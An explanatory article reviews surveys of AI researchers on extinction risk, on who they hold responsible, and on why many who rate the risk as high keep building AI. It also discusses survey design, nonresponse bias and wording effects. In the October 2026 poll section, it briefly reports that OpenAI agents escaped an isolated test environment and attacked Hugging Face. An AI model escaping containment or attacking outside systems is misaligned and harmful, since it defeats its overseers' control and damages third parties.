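# Surveys of AI researchers on their own responsibility for AI risk

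## What these studies ask, and whom they ask

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers say that AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and most of them continue to build it. Social scientists have studied this mainly through surveys, and less often through interviews and experiments. The results are easy to misread because questions about risk, responsibility and refusing work seem similar but measure different things.

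A researcher may put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at one in ten and still spend her working week training a model more capable than her company's last one. She isn't necessarily contradicting herself, since she may believe that someone else would train the model if she didn't, or she may avoid thinking about it. The combination still looks strange from outside. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares it to Boeing's head of safety giving passengers those odds for the next generation of aircraft.

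The question became pressing in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic is one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Over the previous year, AI systems had become much better at acting on their own and at speeding up AI research.

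Researchers who think AI is very dangerous but keep working on it are much harder to explain if they work on capabilities than if they work on safety. The main puzzle is therefore why people with high stated risk estimates (the probabilities they give when asked) continue to do capabilities work. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main aim is to make AI systems more able, while safety research mainly aims to reduce the harm they might do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) drew the line in much the same way for its respondents, and did not count any reduction in risk that comes merely from making systems more capable. Its examples of safety research included formal verification, work on long-term existential risks and policy research, and some respondents saw a version that also listed methods for finding and reducing bias in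 models. This category is broad, and its boundary is blurry in practice because it depends on people's aims. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can both make it safer and increase subscription sales.

### Risk, responsibility and conduct

Grace and colleagues asked researchers what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Some respondents instead got a version about human inability to control advanced AI systems, and others got one limited to the next 100 years. None of the versions mentions the respondent, so a researcher can answer "ten per cent" while believing that the danger will come from a rival company or from a kind of system she does not work on.

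O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities because, in their view, it treats them as people with privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Their own survey, run from University College London (UCL), included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The objection is strong against reading the probabilities as forecasts, but weaker here, because a researcher's responsibility depends on what she believes about her work, even if she is a poor forecaster. Neither question can replace the other, since someone may give extinction one chance in ten and still name disinformation as her greatest worry because she thinks it is certain.

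In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible each kind of actor is for addressing each AI risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). This was a Delphi study, a method in which experts typically give ratings over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The definition of responsibility behind the ratings appears in a note in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a companion paper about how large companies respond to AI risks. It covers how much the actor should lead the effort, how far it has special skills or resources, and how much it causes the harm.

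These parts of responsibility don't always go together. A regulator may have a strong duty to lead but have done little to cause the harm, while a small firm that releases a dangerous model may cause a great deal of harm and lack the means to put it right. Two experts can therefore give the same rating of 4 for different reasons. The experts also rate whole categories of actor, such as developers of general-purpose AI or the bodies that govern it. A researcher at one of those developers can agree that "developers" deserve a 5 and think this refers to her chief executive. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) asked instead who should be responsible for the safe *use* of AI, according to its summary. Because use comes after training, respondents may think of the people who deploy a model as well as those who made it.

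Respondents to a question about conduct say what they would do in a described situation. For example, if your employer moved you to a project that you believed raised the risk of a catastrophe, would you object to your manager, refuse the work, resign, or go to a journalist? The answer is a stated intention, which may differ from what the person actually does. Respondents may overstate their willingness to act, because stating an intention carries no risk, while acting on it may mean losing a salary or a work visa. The danger can also be clearer in a questionnaire than in a real project, which usually arrives as a series of small tasks, none of which seems like the moment to refuse. Respondents may also understate their willingness to act, since someone who expects to stay on a project may find that she cannot do so when the situation arises.

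None of these answers determines the others. The researcher with the one-in-ten estimate may hold governments responsible and not plan to refuse any work. A colleague who thinks extinction very unlikely may be ready to resign over an autonomous weapons contract. Another may hold herself partly responsible and see that as a reason to stay and keep watch.

### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" has several senses, and a respondent who ticks "somewhat responsible" does not say which one she means. For example, an engineer might be one of a few hundred people working on a large training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. He keeps thousands of chips working in step, and when some of them fail he restarts the run from its last saved state. A year after the model's release, criminals might use it to plan an attack that kills people.

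Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, or to blame, for harm already done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of it share three conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, the ability to know and consider the possible consequences, and the freedom to act otherwise. The engineer partly meets each condition. He contributed causally, but if he had stayed at home, a colleague would have restarted the run, perhaps some hours later. He could not have foreseen this attack, although he may well have read warnings about similar attacks. Nobody forced him to take the job. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination from genetically modified crops, adds wrongdoing and capacity to the conditions and raises a difficulty that also applies to the engineer. If a farmer plants a crop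 that later turns out to be harmful, the limits of what he knew make it hard to judge whether he could have foreseen the harm and whether he did wrong at all.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent future harm. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* illustrates the contrast with a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister. After the shooting, one can ask what blame the marksmen and their commanders bear for his death. Before it, they had duties to protect bystanders, relatives and fellow officers. For the engineer, the forward-looking question is whether, while the run is still going, he owes it to anyone to find out what the model will be able to do, to report a strange result, or to stop. He can have such a duty without having caused any harm. For extinction, this sense of responsibility matters most because nobody would be left to hold anyone to account.

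Responsibility can also mean the duties of a person's social role. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes this idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished these duties from causal responsibility, legal liability, and the mental capacity to understand norms and act on them. The engineer's role is to keep the training run going and report faults, while another team tests the finished model for dangerous abilities. He may do his job well and rightly be called a responsible engineer, even if it is nobody's role at the company to ask whether the run should happen. When he says "that isn't my responsibility", he may be describing his job correctly, but that doesn't settle whether he has a moral duty beyond it. A questionnaire that doesn't specify which sense it means will group answers about job duties with answers about moral duties.

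The causal question is harder still when a few hundred engineers are involved. Philosophers speak of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of earlier reports, and concluded that it was hard to place the blame on a single person. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum also noted that the programmer who made the faulty choice is usually not the user whose action directly triggers the harm.

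Each person's share of responsibility does not necessarily shrink as the number of people grows. John Ladd, another philosopher quoted in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, held that one person's responsibility does not rule out anyone else's. The design of a questionnaire can settle this point without anyone noticing. If respondents rate each actor separately, as the Delphi panel did, they can give every actor a 5. If they must choose one actor from a list, they cannot report that they hold both the government and the developers fully responsible.

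### Whom the surveys reach

AI researchers have no equivalent of a medical register, as O'Donovan and colleagues found, so survey teams use publications to build their sampling frames, the lists of people from which respondents are drawn. Grace and colleagues included researchers who had published in 2022 at any of five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. O'Donovan and colleagues included authors with papers on arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They chose arXiv partly because researchers in firms use it too.

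| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time of survey | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Names collected | about 21,800 | 165,226 |
| People emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Responses | 2,778 | 5,318 completed, 4,260 analysed |
| Reported response rate | 15% | 7.6% |
| Payment | $50 or a donation | none |

The two response rates are calculated differently. Grace and colleagues removed 1,607 failed addresses and divided their responses by the remaining 18,459. The UCL survey's 7.6% matches the 7,595 questionnaires that people started. About 5.3% of those invited completed the questionnaire, and about 4.3% were included in the final analysis. Payment probably explains part of the difference between the rates. Grace and colleagues piloted the survey with two groups, found that the one offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, and then extended the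 offer to everyone.

Rates this low are ordinary for long invitation lists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that puts the expected rate at around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But an ordinary rate can still mislead. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not, and for an average or a percentage its size is

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average).

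Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 researchers would refuse a certain kind of work, and that 20% of them answer the survey, compared with 10% of the rest, because they care more about the subject. The survey team receives 400 answers from refusers and 800 from the others, so it reports that a third would refuse, when the true figure is a fifth. Because the overall response rate is 12%, the error equals 88% of the difference between those who answered and those who did not. Doubling the number of invitations would not help, because the two groups would still answer at the same rates.

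The direction of the bias is hard to guess. A survey about AI risk may attract people who are worried, or people who are tired of hearing about doom and want to say so. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague so that neither group would know what the survey would ask. In the journal version of 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team could compare people only by what it already knew about them, which did not include the opinions of those who didn't respond.

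The sampling frame also affects who counts as an "AI researcher". Conference authors include people who have never worked with a large language model. The arXiv frame is wider and includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. In the UCL sample, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% worked in industry or government. The questionnaire was only in English. Many people in these samples would not be asked to work on a frontier training run, so they have no opportunity to refuse.

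Software developers are a much larger group than AI researchers, and most of them use AI or build products on it without training models. Surveys of developers can serve a narrower purpose by showing how engineers who report to managers treat ethical objections to an assignment, though those objections will seldom concern human extinction.

Staff of frontier developers are the hardest group to survey. There are few of them, and the handful of companies they work for have no reason to hand out staff lists. A sample drawn from publications will miss many who don't publish, quite possibly including the engineers who run the training. Duties of confidentiality may keep staff from answering questions about their work, or leave them unsure whether they may. Anonymity is also harder to promise in a small population, where employer, team and seniority together can identify one person, and few employees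 would want a manager to learn that they had chosen "would resign" on a survey. Each of these obstacles probably deters critics and loyal staff to different degrees, so nonresponse bias could be worst in the group whose answers matter most. Former employees can often speak more freely, but their views may differ from those of people who stayed.

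## Surveys of the risk researchers see in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers four times how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer has always been at least 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or do similarly irreversible harm. The two results are compatible, even though they can be quoted to support opposite claims about whether researchers are frightened. A risk estimate doesn't show what worries a researcher most, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about a likelier harm.

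### From 2016 to 2023

In 2016, the survey team asked researchers to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist. The term means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. Almost all the questions stayed the same in 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so these rounds are easier to compare with each other than with surveys by other teams. Grace and colleagues note that when Zhang and colleagues offered the same five outcomes to a similar group in 2019, the median for the worst was 2%.

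The 2022 round closed in August with 738 respondents, 17% of those contacted. All the respondents had published at one of two large machine learning conferences. Their median for the worst outcome was 5% again, their mean was 14%, and 48% of them gave it at least a 10% chance. In the 2023 round, the mean fell to 9% and the share giving at least 10% fell to 38%. ChatGPT and two widely signed public letters about AI's dangers came out between the two rounds, so the publicity doesn't seem to have made researchers more pessimistic, at least on this measure. The 2023 sample covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest.

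Another survey from 2022 covered natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers, out of a target population of 6,323, whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. "Plausible" has no fixed probability, so a researcher who gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance could reasonably agree or disagree. The 36% therefore doesn't reliably measure how many researchers were worried.

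The 2023 round, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, is the best documented. All 2,778 respondents were meant to see the question about high-level machine intelligence, and each then received one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
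| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the first wording. The mean is higher because answers can be far above 5% but not far below it. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 15.6%, and one person accounts for most of the mean. The real answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compared them with the much more uniform answers of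 241 language models. Saying that "the average AI researcher thinks there is a 16% chance of catastrophe" therefore describes the typical researcher poorly. The share who gave 10% or more, nearly half on the first wording, is the most useful figure for understanding why people with high estimates go on building AI, because it shows how many such people there are.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Nearly two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those asked, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can evidently hold this view and still give extinction a substantial chance.

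### What had changed by December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published in 2023 at the same six venues as before, and 2,052 people (10%) responded. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The fullest press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

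On the first wording in the table, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also gives a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%. The median doubled partly because respondents tend to choose round numbers. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more and the median was 5%, so hardly anyone chose a figure between 5% and 10%. A shift of a few respondents in every hundred to the higher figure was therefore enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

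The share of respondents who gave 10% or more is a more stable measure. In December 2024, it was 51% across all three direct wordings, and 26% gave 25% or more. Pooling the three 2023 groups the same way gives about 46.5%, so the share rose by four or five percentage points. That is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. But the response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, and a shift this small could come from a change in who answered rather than a change in researchers' views.

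Opinion about the pace of AI research also shifted slightly. In 2023, 39% of respondents said that faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 35% said slower. By the end of 2024, each view had 34% support, and support for "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9%. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose only from 70% to 72%. It had risen much more between 2016, when it was 49%, and 2022. Respondents also gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, instead of 2047.

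All these answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew names from.

### The single greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues ran the UCL survey in June and July 2024, between the third and fourth AI Impacts rounds. They asked researchers what one thing worried them most and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

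The figure of 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The team counted "alignment and control", which covers keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, as a separate category (4.0%). It did the same with "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers may fall into two of the categories and many won't have concerned extinction. Even then, about seven in eight researchers named something else as their greatest worry. Merging related categories also raises the totals for other worries, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

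This is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still rank another danger first. A researcher might also think extinction very unlikely but rank it first because so much is at stake.

The AI Impacts surveys found both high estimates of extreme risk and widespread concern about more ordinary harms. In December 2024, about half of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. In the same survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while only 46% said so about a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, according to Portfolio. Grace and colleagues found that misinformation topped the same list in 2023, at 86%. They point out that respondents may call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous,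 because it is likely, or both.

In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% combines two different answers, and researchers who said the risks and benefits balance may think that both are small or that both are enormous.

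Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), whose work O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis to group those with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Of the other scientists surveyed, 28.8% of the full sample had no clear view either way, 20.6% were simply positive, 9.5% were sceptical and 0.2% were indifferent.

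The survey by Bao and colleagues is useful evidence about the gap between what researchers say about risk and what they do, because it suggests that the most common attitude among AI scientists combines hope and alarm. Scientists with that attitude have a reason to keep working even if they take the danger seriously. But the survey covered AI's social impacts in general, so "high risk" may mean lost jobs or surveillance, and its response rate was only 8%. The respondents who saw high risks may not be similar to those who gave extinction a 10% chance in Grace's survey.

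### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions partly because, they say, researchers cannot predict the future. They also argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, built its own idea of what matters into the questions. A respondent who thinks the subject of extinction is a distraction cannot say so by entering a number. Drawing on the sociology of science, O'Donovan and colleagues also expect the people closest to a technology to be the most uncertain about it, and they think a single percentage hides that uncertainty.

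AI Impacts gives two replies. The first is that the answers are informative even when the individual guesses are poor, because they show that some people who work in AI do worry about existential risk. People have often claimed that nobody in the field does, which would be very reassuring if it were true. The second reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to speed up or regulate a technology already rests on a guess about its benefits and harms, and AI Impacts would rather have the open guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. It accepts that the numbers are rough estimates. The first reply matters more for questions of responsibility, which depend on what researchers believe, however badly they forecast.

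A small poll by the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* supports O'Donovan and colleagues on another point. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, others thought it low, and a third group said that far too little is known to make an estimate. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 95% of respondents answered a direct extinction question. AI Impacts reasonably treats this as a sign that the question did not drive people away. But some of those who typed "5" may also have thought that far too little is known to make an estimate, and had no way to say so in the survey.

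AI Impacts also criticises the UCL survey. It puts that survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 round, and objects that O'Donovan and colleagues excluded about 20% of completed questionnaires and reported no effort to measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts' fourth round later had a response rate of 10% and dropped 23% of responses. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, while the UCL team kept only those who had ticked a consent box. AI Impacts still seems to have done more to look for bias, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge some self-selection among their respondents.

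### How wording, order and nonresponse move the figures

Some differences between wordings are hard to defend logically. If humans die out because they can't control AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so the second probability in the table cannot be higher than the first. Yet the median answer was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the underlying difference of 51% against 47% is small enough to be chance. Still, the medians suggest that researchers didn't work out their answers from a settled view of how the catastrophe would happen.

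The answer format seems to matter more. The mean was 16.2% when people gave a single probability for extinction or disempowerment, but 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. One would expect the second figure to be higher, because "extremely bad" is the broader category and that question told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Having to assign shares to four other outcomes probably lowered the highest answers.

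The figures can be lower still when a survey asks about a narrower outcome or sets a deadline. In a 2022 study cited by Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100, leaving out disempowerment. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Estimates are higher when less severe harms count. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years under business as usual.

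Karger and colleagues found the largest known effect of question wording among people outside the field. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds for other rare events. Someone used to round percentages may write "5%" to mean "unlikely", and may consider a much smaller number only when reminded that some events have odds of one in millions. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less susceptible because of their training in mathematics. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which suggests that inexperience with small numbers is not the only cause of high answers.

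Even so, the same researchers gave inconsistent dates. They expected machines to be able to do every *task* better than humans about 70 years before they could do every *job* better, although the two events sound nearly the same. When Grace and colleagues gave a probability and asked for a number of years, the answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years when they gave a number of years and asked for a probability. Estimates of extinction risk are unlikely to be much more reliable, so it would be unwise to base an argument about a researcher's duties on whether she said 5% or 10%.

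Question order could also have an effect. Everyone in the 2023 survey gave a probability for an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome before reaching the direct extinction question at the end. A respondent who had already written 5% could easily repeat it when a similar question came up. Some of the agreement between the medians, which AI Impacts presents as a sign that the result is robust, may therefore come from respondents trying to be consistent. To guard against a different order effect, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.

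Nonresponse could in principle change the results more than any of this. Suppose that only half as many nonrespondents as respondents would have given extinction a 10% chance or more. On the first wording, that would be 23.5% of nonrespondents against 47% of respondents. With a response rate of 15%, the true share would be

0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 23.5% ≈ 27%.

A quarter of the field would still be a lot of people, but it would no longer be nearly half.

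AI Impacts has some evidence, besides the vagueness of its invitation, that the bias isn't this large. It looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This rules out committed campaigners as the source of the result. It is weaker evidence about the effect of researchers who recognised AI Impacts' name, disliked its outlook and deleted the email. A tiny informal poll suggested that people with such reasons might make up about 10% of nonrespondents, though AI Impacts doubts there are that many.

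The known differences between groups don't all bias the results in the same direction. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so including more of them would have raised the overall estimates. Women responded at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. This optimism could produce either high or low estimates of danger, since a researcher who expects very powerful machines soon has reason to expect both greater benefits and greater risks.

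### A poll from October 2026

By autumn 2026, every large survey of researchers' views on extinction was nearly two years old or older. Answers from 2023 and 2024 can't reflect more recent events. In July 2026, as SMARTmania reports, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Coxon resigned, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development.

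The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It asked how plausible it was that an AI system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% said very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. Nearly half (48.5%) still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development.

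These are the most recent figures and also the weakest. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 researchers at random, the true share behind a 30% result could easily be anywhere from about 21% to 39% of the field. Online polls rarely have nearly random samples, and people may have been more willing to answer one about AI's dangers after a month of alarming news. Cybernews also accepted anyone who had contributed to a preprint, whereas AI Impacts draws its names from six selective venues.

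The poll does at least show that some researchers had stopped seeing advanced AI as a distant prospect. About 22% said that artificial general intelligence already existed, which Cybernews defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 26% said that AI could already improve itself with little human help. AI Impacts set a higher bar for high-level machine intelligence, so its respondents' date of 2042 doesn't directly contradict these answers. But a researcher who now gives AI a 5% chance of ending in disaster may be talking about a system that her own employer is training, while one who gave the same answer in 2016 was thinking of machines that might arrive long after she retired.

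## Surveys of whom researchers hold responsible

A researcher who thinks that her employer's next system could end in disaster may still believe that preventing it is someone else's job. Survey teams have asked who is responsible much less often than they have asked how large the risk is. When asked, most AI researchers agree that the makers of AI are responsible for its effects and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. But hardly any surveys ask respondents about their own responsibility, so a researcher can agree with both statements while thinking of other people.

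### Makers and users

Two thirds of the researchers in the UCL survey agreed that the people who create AI systems "should be held responsible" for the systems' real-world effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers of a technology have often found it easy to pass responsibility for its effects to its users.

The statement is demanding if taken literally. It refers to people rather than companies and sets no limit on the effects, so it could make an engineer answerable for a crime that a stranger commits with his model years later. But respondents could agree without thinking it applied to them. Most worked at universities or research organisations, and an astronomer who uses AI to sort telescope images may not think of herself as creating AI systems. Respondents could also agree and still think users and governments share the responsibility, because the question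 did not make them choose. And they may have meant only that creators are answerable for harm after it happens, not that they have a duty to prevent it.

The same researchers put less emphasis on creators when they wrote about their greatest worry. Many named misuse or careless use, and O'Donovan and colleagues observe that this view treats the technology and its creators as neutral and places the problem in how people use it. Only 3% of answers mentioned developers or users avoiding or shifting responsibility. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so it is often unclear whom they had in mind. When a fraudster uses AI to clone a pensioner's voice, for example, the word "misuse" draws attention only to the fraudster, although the company that released the system without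 safeguards also had a chance to prevent the fraud.

O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a "division of moral labour" in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how people use it. They also find that researchers don't regard AI as morally neutral. For example, only one in four respondents thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Among researchers in industry, 43% said companies should need the creator's explicit permission, close to the 47% among those in academia. Many people in industry were evidently willing to impose an expensive duty on companies like their own, although they wouldn't have to pay for it themselves.

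The UCL team also asked researchers some questions from surveys of the British public. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports, as one of its main findings, that the two groups disagree about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. NatCen, a British social research organisation, reports that 58% of the public thought an independent regulator should ensure AI is used safely, though adults under 45 leaned towards oversight by companies. According to UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, more than 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. These answers mainly concern supervision, and people who want a regulator for AI may also expect a great deal of the engineers.

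### The belief that general AI is inevitable

In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The survey did not define AGI or give a date, so those who agreed may include both researchers who expect a company to build it within five years and researchers who think somebody will build it eventually because they see no law of nature against it.

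The belief that AGI is inevitable matters because people usually excuse someone for failing to prevent what she could not have prevented. If AGI will arrive whatever any one researcher does, she can't have a duty to stop it. But she may still affect when it arrives and how dangerous it is. For example, her resignation might delay a project by a month, or her tests might find a fault that would otherwise reach the public. She would be responsible for those choices even if AGI were inevitable.

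AGI also depends on researchers continuing to work on it. If thousands of them carry on because they believe AGI is inevitable, their belief helps bring it about. A single researcher can reasonably treat the others' behaviour as fixed, but a government or large professional association has less excuse for doing so, because it may be able to change what many researchers do at once.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Of the whole sample, 29% supported this and about 40% were against it, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Yet those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable).

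The 5% who named these worries may not be the people who wanted faster development, so the survey doesn't show that frightened researchers use inevitability as an excuse for speed. Both results could also come from confidence that the technology will work. A researcher who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason to expect larger benefits and larger dangers, while one who doubts it is more likely to worry about hype. Hype was the greatest worry for 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable and 2% of those who did.

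Researchers may also feel they have little control over AI's direction. A majority in the UCL survey thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues began with the hypothesis that researchers help decide AI's direction, but they accept that private capital and national security may matter more. If they do, a researcher who says her choices make little difference may be right, at least when she acts alone.

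### Companies and governments

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has the most detailed ratings of responsibility, but only for types of actor, not individual researchers. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's anonymous reasons, which should help separate real disagreement from misunderstanding.

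For each of 24 risks, the experts rated seven types of actor:

- developers of general-purpose AI
- developers of specialised AI
- organisations that deploy AI
- providers of computing power, cloud services or data
- governments, regulators and standards bodies
- users
- people whom AI affects even if they don't use it.

The experts gave the highest responsibility ratings to general-purpose developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with medians of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. The people AI affects mostly received medians of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and the users the most vulnerable. The results are less clear for the actors in between. The paper describes the responsibility of infrastructure providers as comparatively low in one passage and as moderate to high for many risks in another.

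The experts agreed most about who had primary responsibility and least about who had a moderate share. The paper reported a consensus only if at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. Ratings of general-purpose developers met this strict test for most risks. But agreement among these experts doesn't necessarily extend to AI researchers in general. The panel consisted of specialists in AI's harms, some of whom had volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. The team reported ratings only for the panel as a whole, so the results don't show whether employees of AI companies rated developers more leniently than outsiders did.

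One expert gave developers the highest rating because they decide how a model is designed, including details such as its default settings. This is a good reason to hold a company responsible, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone who works there. A head of research may decide what kind of model to train, while an engineer who replaces faulty chips has almost no say. The same reasoning would rate the head of research high and the engineer low. The study can't show whether the experts would agree, because both people fall into the category "developer". The only individuals with their own categories are users and people affected by AI, neither of whom builds it.

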